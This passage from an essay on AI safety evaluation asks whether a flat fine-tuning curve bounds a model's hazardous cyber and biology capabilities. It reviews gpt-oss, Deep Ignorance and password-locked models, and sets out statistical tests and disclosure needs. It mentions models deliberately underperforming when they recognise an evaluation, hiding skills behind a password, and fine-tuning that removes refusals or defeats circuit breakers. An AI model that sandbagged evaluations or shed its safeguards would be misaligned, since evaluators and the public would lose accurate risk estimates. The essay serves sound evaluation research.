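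The researchers also studied why the model failed, which is probably better evidence than the small change in score. Most failures came from weak general skills as an agent, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach. The model had already been trained extensively in such skills, so a few hundred more challenges may well have added little. But some of these failures might disappear with better tools. For example, the model sometimes misunderstood the time limits on its commands, and the researchers acknowledge that their tool setup was simple.

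They also tried other methods, including training on successful solutions and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps. None raised the score by more than four percentage points. But they warn that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, especially on the cyber tests, so a gain of that size could be noise, and noise could also hide a real gain of that size.

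Cybench scores determined when training stopped, so luck on the final test could not affect which checkpoint was chosen. But noise in the Cybench scores could still have ended the run too early. The paper does not describe the stopping rule or report repeat runs with different seeds, so a reader can't estimate how likely this was.

### Why the cyber intervals are too narrow

The cyber results use pass@12, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts. According to a footnote, Wallace and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling each challenge's attempts with replacement, recalculating pass@12, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. They call these 95% intervals, but only 90% of the resampled results lie between those percentiles. If the results were normally distributed, a 95% interval would be about 19% wider.

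A bigger problem is that the intervals come from resampling attempts on a fixed set of challenges, so they leave out the noise from the choice of challenges.

Suppose the model solved 12 of 40 professional challenges on every attempt and never solved the other 28. (The paper's text does not give the real number of challenges.) Resampling those attempts always gives a pass@12 of 30%, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval for 12 of 40, which allows for the choice of challenges, runs from 18% to 45%.

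According to the footnote, the intervals can also be skewed. If the model made 12 attempts at a challenge and succeeded once, a redrawn set of attempts leaves out that success 35% of the time, and the challenge then counts as a failure. A challenge with no successes can never become a success. The redrawn scores can therefore fall below the observed score but never exceed it. This is a problem for an argument that a model is not dangerous, because the upper end of the interval matters most there.

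### Estimating the effect of more attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They fitted the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where k is the number of attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts at the same challenge tending to succeed or fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, each further attempt helps less. The estimate was 367 attempts.

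The formula approaches 100% for any positive p and α, so it implies that the model can solve every challenge given enough attempts. This is false for the invented model, which never solves 44% of its tasks and so cannot exceed a 56% success rate. Its success rate is 35% with one attempt and 53% with four, and a curve of this form through those two values predicts 75% after 17 attempts.

The estimate is also very sensitive to α. If the success rate of a single attempt were 20%, for example, 367 attempts would correspond to an α of about 0.31. The estimate would rise to about 540 if α were 0.29 and fall to about 250 if α were 0.33. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive and give no interval.

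The choice of target matters at least as much. A caption in the paper puts professional human performance at 50% rather than 75%, and the number of attempts needed to reach it in the hundreds. The fitted formula reaches 50% after about 184 attempts when α is 1, and after about 39 in the example where α is 0.31. The researchers suggest that several hundred attempts might be practical for a well-resourced group searching public code for weaknesses, but would deter attackers who need to stay unnoticed on a live system. About 40 attempts would deter those attackers much less.

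For a safety assessment, it is usually better to assume no ceiling than to assume one that is too low. Wallace and colleagues assumed no ceiling, so they did not use their curve to rule out success through persistence. But their forecast can't show whether the model has a ceiling, because the formula doesn't allow one.

### How refusals affect the biology curve

Scores on many biology benchmarks rose substantially during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to greater capability and partly to the model no longer refusing hazardous requests. One test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%.

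A curve like this can rise and flatten without any change in what the model knows. If r is the share of questions it refuses and s is its average score on the questions it answers, then

score = (1 − r) × s.

Suppose a model's success rate on the tasks it doesn't refuse stays at 40% throughout training, while its refusal rate drops from 95% to zero. Its overall score climbs from 2% to 40% and then levels off. This plateau only shows that the model has stopped refusing. To measure growth in capability, an evaluator should start the curve from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or separately plot the success rate on tasks the model doesn't refuse.

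OpenAI also reported results for a version of the model trained by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Most of the improvement in biology came from this training and from access to a web browser. The same approach achieved little in cybersecurity, possibly because the original model never refused the cyber tasks and web browsing rarely helped with them. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its cyber runs and found something useful in only 4%.

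The biology curve also has a linear horizontal axis, which makes late growth look slower than it would on a logarithmic one. The model stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that task. This could reflect a real limit of the model or the training data, which the researchers describe as fairly small and incomplete. They also suggest that restoring the documents they filtered out of the original training data might raise scores further.

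### Comparisons with other models

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models on hazardous tasks, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. They caution against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases that each add little risk could together reach a dangerous level.

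The models used for comparison are now out of date. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI had evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks could not raise its score by removing refusals, so its effort curve would be easier to interpret than the one for gpt-oss.

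Meta also released an open-weight model in August 2026. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as no higher than moderate. An outside reader cannot tell from such a rating whether more fine-tuning would raise the model's score. To judge that, the reader would need results at several levels of fine-tuning effort, along with the number of tasks and training runs used.

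### Restoring knowledge that developers filtered out

A test suite for hazardous capabilities can be much larger if it tests factual knowledge instead of long tasks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on such text to see whether they would learn the missing knowledge. They tested the models on 868 multiple-choice questions and on a second set of 1,076 questions, in which the model had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

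Each model went through four fine-tuning runs of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs updated all the model's weights, and two used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The published curves show the average score of the four runs, with a shaded band one standard deviation on either side.

The filtered models were more resistant than models with other safeguards in nearly every test. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The model is unlikely to have learned the specialised knowledge in the test from Wikipedia text, so circuit breaking had probably hidden that knowledge without removing it.

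O'Brien and colleagues claim that their models resist this amount of fine-tuning. They don't claim that the curves have reached a ceiling, and it would be difficult to show one from these runs. Each run went through the text twice, and the batch size implies that the 305 million tokens include both passes. The last doubling of training tokens therefore added no new text, so the curve could flatten at the end just because the text was limited.

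The shaded band is also narrower than a 95% confidence interval for the average, which with four runs would extend about 1.6 standard deviations either side. The band is harder to interpret because it mixes differences between two fine-tuning methods with differences between runs of the same method. An attacker would keep the best run. If the results were normally distributed, the best of four would score about one standard deviation above the average.

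Guessing makes gains in knowledge look smaller on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of 25 + 75q percent. If q rises by 5 percentage points, the expected score rises by only 3.75 points, so the margin in a plateau test has to be a quarter smaller too.

A model may also guess better than chance. On the original version of the benchmark, choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Shortcuts may still have affected their results. When they trained models on deliberately false text about biological threats, the scores often went up, and they suspect the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the test.

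The fine-tuning curves from O'Brien and colleagues also do not show what a model can do with reference material. When they gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models performed well. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

More recent evidence suggests that filtered knowledge may be easier to restore in a better-trained model. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes 7-billion-parameter models that never had to predict the names of capital cities during their original training. The researchers restored this training at six checkpoints in each of two runs. Models trained from the final checkpoint learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens a new model would have needed. Those trained from the third-last checkpoint needed 15% and 22%, and those trained from the three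 earliest did not reach the required level.

Later checkpoints apparently learned the true facts faster partly because of what the model had already learned from other text, not just because they learn any new fact faster. When the researchers assigned capitals to the wrong countries, the final checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn them as it needed for the correct ones. For a new model, the ratio was only 1.3.

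The study also covered a whole subject, the programming language Rust. A model that had seen only 3% of the usual Rust documents predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

These results don't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, since a small percentage of the original training can still be a lot of text, and neither capitals nor Rust resembles specialised biology. But the results make it risky to assume that a curve that is flat for one model will also be flat for a more capable successor. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the original benchmark, and did not try to match the best models of its size.

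### Whether fine-tuning elicits a skill or teaches it

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures effort as the number of parameters that fine-tuning may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed across tasks and model families.

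This curve flattens partly because the paper scores results relative to full fine-tuning, which counts as 100%. A result near 100% therefore shows only that training more parameters on the same data would add little. Better data might still improve the fully fine-tuned model.

An evaluator could not measure the end of the curve on a small suite. Suppose the hypothetical model scored 5% before fine-tuning and 35% after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap would bring it to 33.5%, and the remaining 1.5 points are less than one task is worth. The standard error of a paired comparison on that suite was 6.1 points, about a fifth of the whole gap.

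The 2026 follow-up, *Bits That Count*, applies the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, their measure of how much information training adds to a model. It can be written as

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training answer i just before it is trained on that answer, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If losses are in bits, a lower loss means the model assigns the right answer a higher probability.

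Suppose the loss starts at 3 bits per answer and ends at 1, and we add up how far it is above 1 on each example. If it drops to 1 immediately after the first example, the total is 2 bits. If it declines steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,000 bits. The starting and final losses are the same in both cases, but the immediate drop suggests that the model already had the skill, while the steady decline suggests that training taught it.

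*Bits That Count* found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This held for arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a single example was enough to elicit much of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

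An evaluator could use this measure to interpret the early part of an effort curve, but it can't replace a test for growth at the end because it describes only how much the model has learned so far. It also needs correct answers to train on, so it does not directly apply to a reinforcement-learning run like OpenAI's, where the model learns from its own attempts. Donoway and colleagues show with simplified models that structure relevant only to rare inputs contributes little to the total. A model could therefore learn a rare but dangerous skill with hardly any effect on the measure.

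*Bits That Count* also estimates how much information a given number of trainable parameters can absorb, and uses this to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. So a LoRA curve may flatten because the added parameters have reached their capacity. This is another reason for O'Brien and colleagues to show their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs separately.

Model size can also matter. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 worked examples gave a 32-billion-parameter model substantial reasoning ability. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions had small or negative gains, even though their loss on held-out data improved. An evaluator who fine-tuned only a smaller model to save money could have found a plateau that the larger model does not have.

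### What a plateau test would have needed

OpenAI's cyber comparison has only two levels of training effort, zero and the full run. No number of doublings leads from zero to the full run, so the comparison can't give growth per doubling. To estimate that growth, Wallace and colleagues would have needed to test at least one more checkpoint, halfway through the run, on the professional challenges.

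They would also have needed about 370 challenges, given the margin, power and 15% rate of changed results assumed in the invented example. If they had limited the claim to the exact challenges in the suite, they could have made up for having fewer challenges by repeating attempts. They would then have had to compare average single-attempt success rates, because pass@12 reduces a challenge's 12 attempts to one pass or fail.

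The biology suites vary more in size. The table shows the one-sided 95% upper bound on growth if two checkpoints scored the same and 15% of the questions changed outcome. The bound treats every question as pass/fail and accounts only for noise from questions and attempts.

| Test | Questions | Upper bound on growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench (laboratory procedures) | 52 | 8.8 points |
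| World-class Biology | 70 | 7.6 |
| Virology Troubleshooting, text only | 101 | 6.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 4.5 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, multiple choice | 868 | 2.2 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, answers rated separately | 1,076 | 1.9 |

Wallace and colleagues used the first four. Only the 200-question test could have ruled out growth of 5 points per doubling in this case, and even if the model had stopped improving, that test would have had only about a 57% chance of showing it.

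The two suites in *Deep Ignorance* are large enough for a 5-point margin. But a model that mostly guesses may change more of its answers between checkpoints. If it guessed independently each time, about 37.5% of the results would change, and the upper bound for the 868 questions would rise to 3.4 points, still just below the 3.75 points that correspond to a 5-point increase in knowledge.

In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the number of training runs limits statistical power more than the number of questions does. Even with unlimited questions, four runs and a 5-point margin would give 80% power only if growth over the last doubling varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. Ruling out growth from further training data would also require the last doubling to consist of text the model had not yet seen.

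## What a real plateau shows about a model's limits

Suppose the developer pays for a suite of 1,000 hazardous tasks, repeats the training with five seeds, and gets scores close to 35% at every checkpoint from 32,000 to 256,000 examples. Noise in the scores no longer explains the flat stretch. The developer now knows that this training method stops helping at about 35%, but another method might still raise the score.

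### What else can hold a score down

The training data are an obvious possible cause of the plateau. Even 256,000 different examples may be variations on a few hundred problems, or cover some kinds of task well and others hardly at all. The developer can check this by keeping the number of examples fixed and replacing some of them with a different kind. But the developer may be unable to get better data. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might fine-tune on a private database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen.

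The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, can flatten a curve by itself. If the rate falls linearly to zero over a run, the second half of the run contributes only a quarter of the learning rate summed over all steps. The last doubling of examples therefore adds much less training than the number of examples implies. Using a separate run for each point, with its own learning-rate schedule, avoids this problem.

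A low learning rate might also keep a model stuck. According to the theory in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), randomness in training eventually knocks a model out of a poor solution, after a waiting time τ that follows

ln τ ∝ B/η,

where B is the number of examples per step and η is the learning rate. Taken literally, halving the learning rate squares the waiting time, so a run that would have escaped after 1,000 steps might need a million. The theory comes from a simplified, linear network, and its authors have yet to test this prediction on the usual benchmarks.

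Khatri and colleagues measured how training settings affect reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimises) changed the fitted ceiling considerably. The order of the training problems and the scaling of rewards mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer who chooses a method from a short pilot run could end up with one that has a low ceiling.

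Limits on tools and time are easier to find. A task that takes the model three hours stays unsolved under a two-hour limit, however much training the model has had. This should be visible in the records of failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning can also stall when tasks give no partial credit. In a common version, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and training strengthens whatever distinguished the successes from the failures. If all 16 attempts fail, there is nothing to strengthen. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail every attempt in 98% of these groups of 16, so its curve can stay near zero for a long time even though it could learn to solve the problem.

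A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises an evaluation.

### Flat stretches that ended

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats a plateau as a sign that training has reinforced nearly all the success the original model could produce. According to the guide, the training logs of such a saturated run show that attempts at the same problem still get different results although the average has reached a ceiling, whereas in a stalled run they soon all get the same result. The guide advises against changing a saturated run's settings to seek further improvement.

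An experiment in *BroRL* by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) partly contradicts this advice. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. They then continued training one copy in the same way and another with 512 attempts per problem.

| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
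| First 3,000 steps | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| Continued with 16 attempts | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Continued with 512 attempts | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| Continued with 512 attempts | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

With 16 attempts, 41% of the samples still came from problems with mixed results, so the guide's test would probably have classified the run as saturated, but it improved anyway. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a small number of attempts misses some correct answers, and an update can accidentally make those answers less likely. An answer with a 1% probability is missing from 16 attempts 85% of the time, but from 512 attempts only 0.6% of the time. However, they also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batches, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the improvement.

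The gains were only one or two points, less than one task on a suite of 40. The model still had room to improve, but the guide would not have badly misled a developer with a 5-point margin.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a far larger late gain. They wrote programming puzzles in a language they invented, which no model could have seen, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 742 of them. Before training, the model scored 0% on this family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. When they rewarded the share of test cases a program passed, the model improved somewhat for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions.

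They then used the partial-credit reward as a warm-up and switched to the pass/fail reward. The share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose to nearly 100%.

An evaluator who tested this second stage after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps would have seen the score grow by less than one point over three doublings. More test tasks would not have helped, because the score really was flat. Partial credit might not have given a warning either, since it levelled off early in the run that used it as the only reward.

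The jump depended heavily on the preparation. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles also led to success, but practice on number puzzles of similar difficulty did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's score stayed at zero even with the partial-credit reward. So a curve at zero may be about to jump or may stay there, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone. These puzzles were synthetic and easy to grade automatically. A hazardous task that takes two hours per attempt would allow much less practice.

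A theorem in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) suggests how a jump could follow a plateau well above zero. In its model of training, a learner practises tasks of several lengths together. It masters one length, spends a long period with almost no reward on the next, and then improves quickly. During that period, practice on the shorter tasks keeps improving the internal features that the longer ones need, even though reward on the shorter tasks has stopped rising. If the invented model learned this way, practice on the kinds of task it already solves could prepare it for some of the other 26 while its score stayed at 35%.

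### Runs that split into two groups

The random seed can also determine whether a run levels off at a high or low score. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size with 200 different seeds, and at many sizes the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group.

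They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one group near 0%, the other at 25% or above |
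| over 20% | all around 25% or above |

Random guessing scores 25% on this test. For the 10% mixture, the split also appeared in the loss, which changes smoothly, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). Pass/fail scoring therefore does not explain the split.

The low group had not relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, so the gap between the groups was largely due to format. Resetting two layers also disturbs a model much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. A model three times as large, trained on the 10% mixture, always scored around 25% or above. The main text lists 80 runs for this model, but the appendix lists 20. If there were 20 and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

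Zhao and colleagues do not show how often fine-tuning on hazardous tasks splits like this, and a developer cannot find out from a single run. Suppose one seed in five leads to the skill. A single run would miss it 80% of the time, and five runs would all miss it 33% of the time. The developer would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the skill. Even the five flat runs on 1,000 tasks are compatible with up to 45% of runs succeeding, and an attacker needs only one successful run.

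### Recovering a skill that the model has

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models. Training on good demonstrations usually unlocked them, and training on one category of mathematics problems also unlocked their performance on the others. But when the task was to explain mistakes in code, the models performed well below their level with the password, even after training on the reference answers.

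They also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a small model that was very bad at the subject and so produced few correct solutions to reinforce. Models that produced random text without the password did not recover.

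Fine-tuning had created most of these locks, which might make them unusually easy to undo. The researchers therefore trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

If a developer has good demonstrations that the model can imitate, a low plateau is fairly good evidence that the model isn't merely hiding the skill. A low plateau is much weaker evidence after reinforcement learning in which the model almost never succeeded at the start. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that hidden skills may be harder to find in real models than in the ones they studied. Their experiments also don't cover skills that a long training run could teach from scratch, as happened with the programming puzzles.

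### Whether an evaluation can set an upper bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has produced a model's best performance, so more training or better tools could always turn a failure into a success. A model might also learn a missing skill from material it reads while working on a task.

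Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the memory-overflow weaknesses in a security benchmark. With the tools and prompts of a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Shah and colleagues cite the same twentyfold improvement, so the two citations count as one piece of evidence.

The example shows that 5% was a very poor estimate of what GPT-4 Turbo could do with better tools. It doesn't show that gains of that size remain after a team has worked hard on tools, prompts and training. Still, it should worry a developer who has varied only the amount of fine-tuning, because a curve can stay flat with more fine-tuning even when better tools would raise the whole curve.

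Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves that every possible method would fail. A lock maker can't prove that nobody will ever pick a lock either, but can test how long it withstands a skilled person with particular tools. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of a model. Evaluators can in principle assess that risk if they are better at this than the attackers. But Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations very probably miss capabilities, and they doubt that evaluators can match states, whose abilities are secret. They don't accept the argument for an AI system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to draw out.

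Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of work. They see "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation is enough. To be safe, an evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

That is a judgement about costs, and it is more persuasive for a model that the developer can withdraw than for one whose weights are public. A developer who does less than the attacker also loses the bound. The score is then too low by an unknown amount, and the developer has to compensate with a larger margin below the danger line. *Safety Cases* calls for such a margin because it is hard to rule out that later tools will make even a weak model dangerous. The margin may have to be very large. For example, with a danger line at 50%, the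 early GPT-4 Turbo result would have been 45 points below it, and the Naptime tools would have closed that gap entirely.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic about bounding the risk from human attackers, if several conditions hold. The evaluators must be more capable than the attackers they stand in for. They must test the model under fixed conditions and repeat the test when tools or training methods improve. The weights must also be secure, so that the developer can respond if a new test gives a worse result. Redwood suggests, for example, that 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. Both groups would have access to newly published methods.

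Comparing numbers of people is a rough test, because a small group may find an approach that a large one missed, or get a lucky training run. Evaluators can also be systematically wrong. Redwood Research notes that a model may do worse imitating human demonstrations than using its own strategies. In one research benchmark, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

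The conditions are hardest to meet for models with open weights. The developer can repeat the tests after release but can't withdraw the model. Redwood also doubts that any team could represent the whole machine-learning research community. A plateau in such a model therefore supports a claim about the attackers and methods of the time, and that claim weakens as methods improve.

### A claim about a stated attacker

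A developer can avoid claiming anything about the model's absolute limit. For an attacker who uses method M and can afford effort E, the claim is

U(M, E) < L,

where L is the danger line and U is the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the score the attacker would reach. To defend it, the developer would have to:

1. Describe the attacker's budget, training data, tools and number of training runs.
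2. Show that its own methods and data are at least as good.
3. Train up to the attacker's budget, or choose a way to project the score before seeing any results.
4. Calculate the upper limit, with allowance for the choice of tasks, the training seeds and the projection.
5. State when the claim expires, for example after a set number of months or when a better method appears.

The simplest projection for the invented model assumes that each further doubling adds as much as the last one did. For each task, the developer takes the result at 32,000 examples (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and adds k times the change since 16,000, where k is the number of further doublings. After three doublings, the 11 tasks the model solved at both checkpoints count as 1 each, the three it solved only at 32,000 as 4, the three it solved only at 16,000 as −3, and the rest as 0. The average is 35%, with a standard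 error of 22.5 points, so the upper limit is 35 + 1.645 × 22.5, or about 72%.

| Attacker's budget (examples) | Projected score | Upper limit | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35% | 47% | 63 |
| 64,000 | 35% | 54% | 145 |
| 128,000 | 35% | 63% | 310 |
| 256,000 | 35% | 72% | 560 |

The last column assumes that the true score has stopped rising at 35% and that the same share of tasks changes outcome between checkpoints.

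The claim fails for an attacker with 64,000 or 256,000 examples. It holds for an attacker who stops where the developer stopped, but only by 3 points (2 with Wilson's method), and that margin must cover differences between training runs and any grading errors. The table also assumes that growth doesn't speed up. In the mathematics experiments of Cheng and colleagues, extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, far short of the eightfold projection needed here. Extrapolations were less consistent for coding and planning.

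More training may be cheaper than more tasks. If the developer trained on 256,000 examples and the model again solved 14 of 40 tasks, the developer would not need a projection and the upper limit would be 48%, though the claim would still rest on a single seed. If the true score were 35%, the chance of getting 14 or fewer would be a little over 50%. The extra test would take only 80 hours, but the developer would also have to pay for the training and the additional examples.

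### What a report should disclose

Companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty from insufficient elicitation. NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks, recommends that evaluators analyse and report statistical uncertainty. Neither document requires a test for a plateau, so a company could follow both and still publish a flat curve without reporting an upper bound on the curve's growth.

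A reader who wants to check a plateau claim would need:

- the attacker the developer had in mind, and how the developer's effort compares with that attacker's;
- the starting model, whether it refuses hazardous requests, and the type of fine-tuning;
- the number of different training examples, how often the model saw each one, and the learning-rate schedule;
- the time limit, tools and number of attempts per task;
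- the result of every checkpoint on every task, with code names for the tasks if necessary;
- the number of training runs and the score of each, including the best;
- the margin, danger line, stopping rule and projection, and the date when the developer chose them;
- the upper limits on growth and on the projected score, and which sources of noise they include;
- the faults found in failed attempts, and the changes that would require a new test.

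Results by task matter because an average can hide a late jump. Sun and colleagues recommend separately tracking the problems that a strong model never solves. If the invented model began to solve one or two of those but by chance failed a few easier tasks it had solved before, its total could stay at 14.

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish, especially the tasks and the training data. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving independent reviewers a report on the elicitation and transcripts of individual runs. The reviewers could then look for mistakes that confidence intervals don't account for, such as a time limit that stopped the model just before it finished.
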